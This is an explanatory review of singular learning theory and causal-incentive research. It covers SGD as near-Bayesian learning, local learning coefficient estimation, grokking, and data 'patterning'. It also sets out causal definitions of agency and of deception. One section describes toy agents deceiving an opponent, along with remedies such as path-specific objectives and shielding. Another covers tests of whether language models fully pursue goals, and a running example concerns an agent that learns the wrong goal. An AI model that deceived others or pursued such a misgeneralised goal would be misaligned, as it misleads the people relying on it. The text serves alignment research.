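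Skalse argues that networks generalise because their parameter-function maps strongly favour functions with short descriptions, and because SGD behaves roughly like a random choice among the parameter settings that fit the data. If both claims are true, he sees no further need for singular learning theory to explain generalisation. He also finds the theory's infinite-data theorems uninteresting, because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation with unlimited data.

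### What each side conceded

Murfet replied in the comments that λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already nearly right, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Halving the allowed error divides the volume of acceptable settings by about 2^λ, so specifying an acceptable setting takes about λ more bits with each halving.

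He then separated two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory nearly answers, apart from doubts about infinite data, SGD and Watanabe's variance condition. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, which he concedes the theory is far from answering. The theory does restate the second question in terms of the expected error of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior. This error is about L + (λ + ν)/n, where L is roughly the loss of the best nearby setting and ν is the singular fluctuation, so an answer would still have to explain why L, λ and ν are small for real networks and data. Murfet also granted that introductory posts had left some readers believing that the theory had settled the second question.

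Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better. He agreed that his polynomial is pathological, that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and that the theory may help explain phase transitions.

Another commenter suggested why λ and simplicity might be related in networks. A network with one input and ReLU activations computes a piecewise linear function. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the breakpoint between them can slide without changing the function, so functions with fewer pieces leave more parameters free. Skalse thought this was probably true of networks, but pointed out that it depends on their parameter-function map and does not hold for other models.

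Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the claim that the theory "abstracts away" from the prior and the map, because λ is calculated from the true distribution, the prior and the map. He is right about λ, but this doesn't answer Skalse, because Watanabe's theorem holds equally for maps that favour complicated functions. Forré also granted that most people train with SGD and care about finite samples. He suggested that the real complaint is that deep learning researchers want something the theory doesn't currently provide.

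Skalse is a critic of the theory but doesn't regard its Bayesian approximation of SGD as a serious problem. Murfet thinks the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning is probably bigger than Skalse believes. Vaintrob, in the same discussion, says many people underestimate this gap. He argues that without it, we can't explain why networks capable of learning the general rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead.

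### Late training as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) try to close this gap. They start from the observation that weights slow down late in training. A particle in Brownian motion travels a distance proportional to the square root of time, but the distance the weights travel grows more slowly, much as it does for water in clay, which has few channels to move through.

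In their model, the low-loss settings are the pores, and λ is a fractal dimension that measures how much room they offer. A second dimension, d_s, describes how quickly a training run spreads through them. The distance a run travels in time t is proportional to t^(d_s/(2λ)). For one small language model, they estimate λ at 32 and d_s at 21.4, which gives an exponent of 0.33. Ten times as many steps would take its weights about 2.2 times as far, compared with 3.2 times for Brownian motion.

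If this process reaches a steady state, the probability of a setting within a small region is proportional to e^(−L/D), where L is now the average training loss at that setting and D is an effective rate of diffusion. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian posterior after n examples is proportional to e^(−nL). The steady state is therefore a tempered posterior, with the total loss multiplied by β = 1/(nD). D depends on λ, so β varies between regions. This variation is how the model accounts for some regions being harder to reach.

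The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The training method is plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, not an adaptive method such as Adam.
- The run is near a point where the gradient vanishes, and λ is constant in the region.
- The noise is equally strong in every direction.
- A steady state exists.

The assumption about noise is hard to defend. Hennick and De Baerdemacker prove that the difference between the real noise and uniform noise shrinks as the learning rate falls. But in their model all the noise shrinks in the same proportion, so noise that acts in only a few directions still acts in only those directions, no matter how small the learning rate is.

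They tested the model on image classifiers, small language models and simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. The distances follow a power law closely, but this hardly tests the role of λ. They find d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so if λ is roughly constant during a run, any other value of λ would have fitted equally well. Their prediction that d_s never exceeds λ then means only that the exponent never exceeds 1/2. The correlation between λ and total distance across the digit networks is more informative, and it was strong for SGD but not for Adam.

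To test the link with the posterior, they trained 500 small networks from random starts on 512 points arranged in two crescents and grouped the solutions into clusters. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did, but after the correction the two distributions almost matched.

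This is weaker evidence than it looks. They started the SGLD runs from solutions that SGD had already found, so the test could easily miss parts of the posterior that SGD never reaches. They also chose D's one free constant, a length scale ξ, by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD results. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is small, but for a given d_s, the formula D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s) implies this only if ξ is above 1, and they used 0.5.

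### A network whose path we can solve

In a deep linear network we can calculate the path exactly. Suppose a network has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, and the correct map stretches three perpendicular directions, called modes, by factors of 4, 2 and 1. The inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode has one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second, and the network has learned an amount a = uv of it. Gradient flow changes u at a rate v(s − a)/τ and v at a rate u(s − a)/τ, where s is the mode's strength and τ sets the time scale. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and we recover Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's equation,

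τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation. Its solution from a starting value a₀ is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

which reaches half of s at time (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1). The loss is half the sum of (s − a)² over the modes. With τ = 1 and a₀ = one millionth, it falls in a staircase:

| Modes learned | Time when the latest is half learned | Loss on the plateau | λ if the target had only these modes |
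| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0 | 4.5 |

Until the last mode is learned, each plateau is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In simulations of a two-layer linear network, *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) found that as the network learned each mode, the curvature of the loss changed from negative to positive in at least one direction.

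A Bayesian learner would also learn the stronger modes first. If the outputs have noise of unit variance, leaving out a mode of strength s adds about ns²/2 to the free energy. As n grows, this soon outweighs any reduction in λ log n. But the Bayesian learner moves through the stages as examples accumulate, whereas gradient flow goes through all of them on a fixed set of data. The timing of gradient flow also depends on a₀, which doesn't appear in the posterior, and if a₀ is zero, training never leaves the first plateau.

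*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise doesn't remove the staircase. It also derives the long-run distribution of each mode under SGD. If the training labels contain random errors, this distribution is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, the same form as Hennick and De Baerdemacker's steady state. Without such errors, SGD ends up with the same distribution over the learned modes as gradient flow. This makes sense because once the network fits every example exactly, every batch has a gradient of zero and the weights stop moving. Whether SGD resembles a tempered posterior can therefore depend on the data as well as the algorithm.

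Some nonlinear networks also learn in stages. Levine cites a proof of this by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few of the inputs. The waiting time before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

### Does complexity rise as the loss falls?

Levine poses this as an open problem called "Opposing staircases". The last column of the table, calculated from Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula, makes the idea plausible, since λ rises or stays level while the loss falls. But those values are for targets that contain only the modes learned so far. With the real target, every plateau but the last is at a saddle, where λ isn't defined because some nearby settings have a lower loss and their volume doesn't shrink to zero with the allowed error.

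Levine suggests one candidate measure of complexity at a saddle, which is the exponent at which the volume of nearby settings with loss within ε of the saddle's, above or below, shrinks with ε. For y = abx with a true slope of 1, the loss near the saddle at a = b = 0 differs from the saddle's by about ab. The area where |ab| ≤ ε is proportional to ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. The exponent at the minimum is 1/2, so by this measure complexity falls along with the loss.

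In the three-mode network, the exponent is 1 at all three saddles and jumps to 4.5 at the minimum. This candidate doesn't produce a staircase, so a proof would need a different measure. The exponent is 1 at each saddle because a surface near the saddle separates the settings with higher loss from those with lower loss, and the strip within ε of the saddle's loss has a width proportional to ε along most of that surface. Levine also suggests running the usual estimator of λ along a simulated staircase, since the estimator returns a number even at a saddle.

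### Unfamiliar data

Even a proof that SGD samples from the posterior wouldn't settle whether the game agent learns "move right" or "go to the coin", since both fit its training levels perfectly.

Levine notes that for linear policies, the choice between them depends on how the designers encode the inputs, not on the starting weights. Suppose an agent's inputs are the coin's direction, encoded as k for right and −k for left, and a constant 1. The agent moves right if a weighted sum of the two is positive. In training the input is always (k, 1), so gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps adding multiples of (k, 1) to the weights, and the starting weights eventually become negligible. If the coin is then on the left, the sum is proportional to 1 − k². With k = 2 the agent goes left to the coin, and with k = 1/2 it goes right and misses it, even though both agents made the correct move throughout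 training.

Nobody has a similar result for two-layer networks of finite width, even those with only two hidden neurons. Levine asks how likely such a network is to follow "move right", and how that probability changes if the designers move the coin in a small fraction of training episodes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard testing can't give enough assurance about widely deployed general systems, because networks that perform equally well in training can follow different rules.

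Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning with neural networks that also covers inputs from outside the training distribution. The work draws on the theory behind Solomonoff's predictor, whose error bound does not require later inputs to resemble earlier ones. There is no such theorem for SGD.

The coin game shows that such a bound can limit a learner's total loss without limiting when the loss occurs. Suppose a Bayesian learner has to predict the correct move in each level, and its prior gives equal weight to the rules "move right" and "go to the coin". If "go to the coin" is correct, the learner's total excess log loss is at most log 2 over any sequence of levels. Seeing the correct move once in a level with the coin on the left is enough for it to discard "move right". But until then it gives both rules equal weight, however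 many levels it has seen with the coin on the right, and the first level with the coin on the left may not come until after deployment.

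## Experiments on small networks

Researchers can measure how quickly a trained network's loss rises around its parameters, whether or not gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's sampling method to do this. They estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is λ computed only near one trained solution.

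### How the estimator works

Let w* be the trained parameters and L(w) the average loss at w on n training examples.

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Pick a small random batch of examples and calculate the gradient g of its average loss at w.
3. Add −(ε/2)(nβg + γ(w − w*)) to w, plus random noise of variance ε in every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. Discard the early values and average the loss over the rest.
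5. Subtract L(w*) from this average and multiply by nβ.

Steps 2 and 3 are SGLD with an extra pull of strength γ towards w*. A long enough run visits each w with probability roughly proportional to e^(−nβL(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2), which is a tempered posterior concentrated around w*. Step 5 relies on Watanabe's result that, under the tempered posterior, the total loss exceeds its minimum by about λ/β on average.

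### What the settings change

Watanabe's theory sets β to 1/log n but doesn't give a value for γ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ must let the sampler move far enough to capture the volume around the minimum, but not so far that it reaches neighbouring minima.

For simple losses, we can calculate the effect of both settings. If the loss rises as ½hx² with distance x along some direction, a long run adds ½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ)) to the estimate. This term is close to the correct value of ½ when the curvature h is well above γ/(nβ), and close to zero when h is well below it. The table applies the settings of four experiments to two one-parameter losses. The first row uses settings from Lau and colleagues, the second from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, and the last two from *Patterning*.

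| Experiment | nβ | γ | Estimate for x² (λ = 0.5) | Estimate for x⁴ (λ = 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear networks, about 1,000 parameters | 8,686 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Modular addition | 30 | 5 | 0.462 | 0.185 |
| Classifying brackets | 100 | 500 | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| Language model, 3 million parameters | 30 | 300 | 0.083 | 0.001 |

These estimates depend on the scale of the loss, but λ does not. For a loss of 100x², the language-model settings would give 0.476. With a strong pull, the estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the loss curves more than γ/(nβ). Statisticians use the same sum, without the half, as the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, and it needs no algebraic geometry. The theory recommends setting nβ to n/log n, which is 30 when n is about 150, so a value of 30 is far below the recommendation for a large dataset.

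According to Lau and colleagues, the step size ε matters most. If it is too small, the sampler doesn't spread out in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They calculate how often a standard correction for such errors would accept a step, and aim for 90 to 95%. A lower rate means ε is too large (their appendix mistakenly reverses this).

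Short runs also give low estimates, so the loss must stop rising before the averaging begins. A direction with curvature h takes about 2/(ε(nβh + γ)) steps to settle. In the smallest linear networks ε was 5 × 10^−7, so a flat direction would have needed four million steps, but the runs had only 10,000. The length of the run therefore limited how far the sampler moved in flat directions of these networks more than γ did.

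The estimate can even be negative if the sampler finds settings with a lower loss than w*. Smaller steps, shorter runs and a stronger pull all make this less likely, but each can introduce its own bias.

In theory, a smooth change of coordinates leaves the local learning coefficient (LLC) unchanged. One such change divides the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and multiplies the next layer's weights by it, which leaves the network's function the same. Lau and colleagues obtained stable LLC estimates across eight orders of magnitude of this constant, but only after setting the step sizes by hand to compensate for the rescaling.

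### Checks on known cases

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models with known values of λ. Lau and colleagues generated random ones with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters and reported estimates for 545 of them. In plots, the estimates follow the theoretical values closely across the whole range, including when gradient descent had found the solution. Larger networks needed smaller steps and longer runs, and some runs diverged. The theoretical value is the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, and Lau and colleagues don't know for certain that the solutions they tested have that LLC.

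The correct answers for this check came from algebraic geometry. The networks had exact singularities because about half of their weight matrices were constructed with reduced rank. The check therefore doesn't establish what the estimator measures in a trained network whose singular values become small without reaching zero.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports numerical results for a smaller test. The network multiplies a 100 by r matrix and an r by 100 matrix, and counting dimensions gives λ = r(200 − r)/2. The fitted curve was 87.342r − 0.429r², which is 11 to 13% too low, ignoring any constant in the fit.

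A second test used polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. These are regular models, so λ is half the number of coefficients, but the estimates came out lower, probably because many coefficients hardly affect the loss. With inputs spread evenly between −½ and ½, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by about 0.00000005, and the pull towards w* outweighs so small a change. There were also only 500 examples, too few to determine all the coefficients at the highest degrees. The estimate depends on what the data can resolve at the chosen settings, whereas λ describes the limit. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval creates singularities, but it can't, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and so never on a whole interval.

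The true λ is unknown for most nonlinear networks, so researchers compare sampling estimates made with the same settings. Lau and colleagues did this in 2023 for ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks by their internal workings, credits the LLC with distinguishing models whose training losses are similar.

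*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of the region around a network in which some cost function stays below a chosen threshold, so the method doesn't need the exponent or a limit. The paper reports reasonable estimates from a few samples, whereas SGLD needs many passes through the data. The method also works far from a minimum, where the LLC isn't defined.

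### Learning in stages

The toy model of superposition is a very small network that stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. Its weights, drawn as arrows, form polygons that can gain corners during training. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that the training loss fell in steps while the local learning coefficient (LLC) rose in steps, the "opposing staircases" that Levine wants explained. They tracked theoretical values of the LLC as well as estimates, so algebraic geometry contributed to the result.

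Hoogland and colleagues then applied the estimator to small transformers, where they found the four or five stages that Murfet described. Their language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In one stage, the model forms an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the text reaches "the" again, the circuit predicts "cat". The group detected the stages from changes in the sampled estimate, without calculating a singularity.

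*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2025) estimates the LLC of individual attention heads in such a model. For each head, the sampler varies only that head's weights and holds the rest of the network fixed. The resulting curves track how the heads differentiate and specialise during training, and they show where in the network a change occurs, which an estimate for the whole model can't do. These estimates also depend on sampling. Because the sampler pulls every weight toward its trained value with the same strength, a difference between two heads could partly reflect the scale of their weights.

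### Grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* trained networks to add modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible sums. The networks had 1,024 hidden neurons that squared their inputs. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated local learning coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as the networks grokked and became more accurate on the other sums. The estimator used only the training sums, so a designer could in principle detect the change without a test set.

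The trace of the Hessian, the total curvature of the loss, is a simpler measurement that gives much of the same information. It also peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. The two measurements diverged only after grokking had finished, when the trace rose again while the LLC kept falling to a plateau. The LLC therefore captures something that total curvature misses, but the difference appeared too late to help detect a change in accuracy.

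The paper also derives formulas for λ. For addition modulo p, a network with K hidden neurons that has learned useful features should have λ = K(3p − 1)/2. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but one direction is lost because rescaling the incoming weights can be offset by rescaling the outgoing ones. The proof uses secant varieties, which describe sums of points on a curved set, to state when the neurons' contributions are independent. This is a substantive use of algebraic geometry, but it concerns smooth points, and the paper assumes that the contributions are independent.

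For p = 53 and K = 1,024 the formula gives 80,896. The paper's formula for a memorising network gives at most 27,136, so taken at face value the formulas predict that λ rises during grokking. The paper allows for trained networks that use fewer distinct neurons, but λ would fall below 27,136 only if they used fewer than 344. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and ignores its weights. The loss depends on only 148,877 numbers, 53 outputs for each of 2,809 sums. At a smooth solution λ can't exceed half of that, about 74,400, so 80,896 is impossible there.

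The final estimate grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. This supports the predicted scaling but not the absolute values, which the paper treats as dependent on the estimator's settings. It is also evidence against the idea that every network that generalises has learned the same compact solution, since wider networks ended with higher estimates.

Lakkapragada tested whether the theory can predict how long grokking takes. The hypothesis, adapted from chemistry, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between memorising and generalising. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The fitted line sloped in the predicted direction but explained little of the variation. The rate of a chemical reaction, however, depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference between their energies, and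 nobody has yet measured such a barrier here. Lakkapragada repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition and called the result inconclusive, because the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions.

### Susceptibilities

An LLC estimate is a single number for a network or a component, and it doesn't show which data are responsible for its value. A susceptibility measures how a feature of the posterior would change if one kind of example became slightly more common. Physicists use the word for the response of a material's magnetisation to a magnetic field.

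To define it for an attention head, let φ be the rise in average loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. Suppose we give a little more weight to one example, whose loss at w is ℓ(w). The posterior weights each setting by e^(−nβL), so the change favours settings where ℓ is low compared with L. The average of φ then changes at a rate proportional to

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

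where Cov is the covariance over the sampled settings. If the example's loss tends to fall where the average loss rises, extra weight on it draws the posterior away from the trained solution, and χ is positive.

This identity is exact for small changes in the data at any finite nβ. It doesn't require a singularity or a limit, so susceptibilities depend on sampling rather than on algebraic geometry. We can estimate susceptibilities for many examples from one set of samples, without retraining the network.

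In the two-layer language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. A singular value decomposition of the table of susceptibilities breaks it into pairs, each consisting of a pattern across tokens and a pattern across heads, and gives the strength of each pair. *Patterning* reports that Baker and colleagues (2025) linked the second pair to induction. The tokens in this pair include the continuations of repeated sequences, and the heads include those of the induction circuit. The pair accounts for 2.2% of the variance, compared with 95.8% for the first pair.

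### Choosing data to produce a structure

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet reverse this inference. They specify a desired change in the heads, divide it among the head patterns, and adjust the data along the paired token patterns. To produce a change of 1, a pair of strength 2 needs an adjustment of 0.5, while a pair of strength 0.1 needs one of 10, which may be too large for the linear formula to hold.

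In the first experiment, researchers multiplied the training loss on the tokens most strongly linked to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of 0, and formed earlier and more strongly at weights of 2 and 4. Models trained with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Changing the weight also had side effects on other patterns, such as numbers and parts of words.

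The experiment shows that the measured tokens matter, but an engineer who already knew that repetition drives the circuit could have found them with a text search. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of the agent and the coin. A transformer must decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data exclude strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested. A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. Li and colleagues had previously found that networks learn one rule or the other depending on their architecture, regularisation and random initialisation.

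Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in networks that had learned each rule and looked for strings that affected the two kinds of network differently. One type is "almost nested", a correct string followed by two extra closing brackets. Another is "almost equal", a string whose counts of opening and closing brackets differ by two. Both rules reject both types, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

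Wang and Murfet predicted that extra almost-nested strings would raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so make it less likely, and the estimates confirmed this. They also expected extra almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but these strings lowered the LLC everywhere, most of all for nesting. They suggest that replacing about two thirds of the incorrect strings changed the data too much for the linear approximation to hold.

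They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the excluded strings, which a network that checks nesting should reject:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes moved training in the intended direction, although one did so for a different reason than predicted. This is some evidence that the Bayesian preference for a low LLC carries over to gradient descent. But there is also an explanation that doesn't involve the LLC. In an almost-nested string, nothing is wrong until the end, when there are too many closing brackets, so adding strings of this type rewards counting. Almost-equal strings tend to have too many closing brackets early on, so a network that checks nesting can reject them easily. Someone might have thought of both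 datasets by asking which rule makes each string easier to classify, though this is easier to see once the measurements have picked out the strings.

To find the strings, Wang and Murfet first had to identify networks that had learned each rule, by testing them on the excluded strings. In the coin game, designers would also need examples of both agents and some levels where the two behave differently. If they had enough of these levels, they could train on them instead. The method would be more useful if they had only a few, or could recognise the two agents but couldn't label the correct behaviour in new situations.

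## Applying causal definitions to trained agents

Drawing a causal influence diagram of the coin game seems easy because the designers wrote the game and chose the reward. With other systems it may be unclear what counts as a decision or a utility, and a plausible diagram can be wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to work out the diagram by experiment.

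### Finding the agent by experiment

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a plug does, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse chooses right.

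The diagram has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, which is another variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. The experimenter changes a mechanism, lets the mouse learn about the change over many rounds, and then checks its policy.

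1. Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The mouse now chooses left.
2. Put the cheese back, and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up in the wrong square. It again chooses left.
3. Make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. Changes to the ice no longer affect its policy, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. Changes to the location of the cheese no longer affect its policy, so the policy was responding to what the choice brings about.

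The choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is the utility, and the position is an ordinary variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. The strongest are that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and that agents respond optimally to every change. The theorem also requires measuring policies exactly, which would take infinitely many rounds. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the simplest version of the search may have to test each pair under all 262,144 settings of the other 18, although faster methods exist.

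The experimenter still has to choose the variables, and the labels depend on that choice. If we leave the cheese out of the diagram, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility. Similarly, a designer who left clicks out of a recommender's diagram could conclude that changing users' moods is the recommender's ultimate goal. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables we know how to measure and set, but they have no general method for finding the right ones.

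The procedure can also miscount agents. When a human and a robot share a utility, it merges them into one agent, which is awkward for alignment research that aims for such shared goals.

### When a published diagram misleads

*Agent Incentives* found no instrumental control incentive on users' opinions in the diagram of its redesigned recommender, which maximises predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this diagram fits two different systems. In one, engineers build the click model from past user data. If posts started to change people's opinions in a different way, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommender's policy. By the causal definition, this recommender is adapting to how it influences people. In the other system, the engineers build the click model in a way that doesn't depend on this influence, so the recommender isn't adapting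 to it.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria can be trusted only when no mechanism except an agent's policy responds to changes in other mechanisms. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers, so this correction came from within the programme.

The incentives we find can depend on which part of a system we call the agent, as in Christiano's Q-learning example. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates rewards and an actor chooses actions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent misses the system's incentive to influence the future state. The procedure finds two agents, a critic scored on its accuracy and an actor scored on following the critic's advice, so the single-agent criteria don't apply.

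### The training process and the trained policy

In the coin game, the test's result depends on whether we apply it to the training process or to the agent it produces. If the designers had put the coin at the left end of every training level, training would have produced an agent that moves left. The training process therefore adapts, and the test identifies collecting the coin as the training process's utility. If the designers move the coin only after training, the agent still moves right, so by this test the agent isn't pursuing the coin.

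Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. They count a reinforcement learning system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy alone. A designer who draws a diagram with the training reward as the utility is therefore analysing what training selects for, and would have to study the trained system's motives separately.

Language models are a less clear case because a model with frozen weights may act differently when its prompt describes a change in the world.

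### Removing a path during training

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a diagram to change what an agent is trained to do. The paper calls part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour.

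In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still blocking it, so it assigns that route no value and goes the long way. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because the agent still responds to changes that it didn't seek.

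They also tested the method on small neural networks that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. In the simulation, users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst, which favoured networks that made their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers instead calculated the score as if users' preferences had stayed fixed or followed a default course.

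Across 100 runs of 2,000 steps, this slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The drift didn't stop, because showing people anything changed their interests, even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and that earlier proposals of this kind assumed it without acknowledging it.

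The experiment shows that the change can affect trained networks as intended. But the researchers had written the simulator, so they could calculate how preferences would have developed. Experiments alone can't determine the path-specific objective for effects that unfold over more than one step, so applying it to real users would require further assumptions.

### A definition of deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) uses causal models to define deception. According to Causal Incentives, a research group that uses causal models to study agents, the paper includes illustrative experiments with reinforcement learning and language models. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns the definition into a program and tries it on two small games.

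One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and the first agent doesn't believe it. Belief is judged by behaviour, so an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be content to follow a different policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

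In the first game, a defender is strong 90% of the time. The attacker can't see whether the defender is strong and wants to attack only a weak one. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 more for standing its ground when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker's best policy is to attack only when the defender retreats. A defender that always stands its ground averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 if it honestly retreats when weak.

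A weak defender that stands its ground meets the definition. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the defender would prefer to retreat when weak, so it intends to prevent the attack. The third condition holds, oddly, because the defender does the same thing whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. This condition would also hold for a defender that didn't know its own strength.

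Sahbane and colleagues compared two remedies. The first, a path-specific objective, removes the defender's influence on the attacker during training. The second, shielding, checks each better-scoring policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. Both produced the best honest policy in this game.

In the second game, one agent sees a number and sends a signal to another agent, which bets on the number. The first agent usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With the path removed, the first agent's signal can't affect its own score, so it learns neither to inform the other agent nor to deceive it. Shielding again found the best honest policy.

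These games have one round, an opponent with a fixed policy, and so few possible situations that the program can check them all. Shielding also needs an initial policy that is known to be safe. Sahbane and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. It shows that a program can apply the definition when it has a complete model of the game. Nobody has an equivalent model for a language model talking to the public.

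### Measuring goals in language models

A language model doesn't come with a causal diagram identifying its decisions and utility. Its decisions could be single words, whole answers or tool calls. Its utility could be its training loss, the approval of the people who rated its answers, or success at the task in its prompt.

Researchers can propose a utility function and test how well it predicts the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a measure of this kind that doesn't require an explicit causal model. But the score depends heavily on the variables chosen. Measuring a language model against the text it outputs wouldn't reveal much, and a system with a strong goal can score low if that goal wasn't included.

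Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, state the goal in the prompt and ask whether a model makes full use of its abilities to achieve it. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so measuring repeatedly helps. With five blocks to choose from, two chosen at random average 15 cm in total, and the tallest two average 17.5 cm. The researchers find out what a model is capable of by testing its measuring separately and simulating the towers it would build with that accuracy. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the real ones 16 cm, the score is 0.5.

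The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models scored below the maximum on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The study excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight that were tested.

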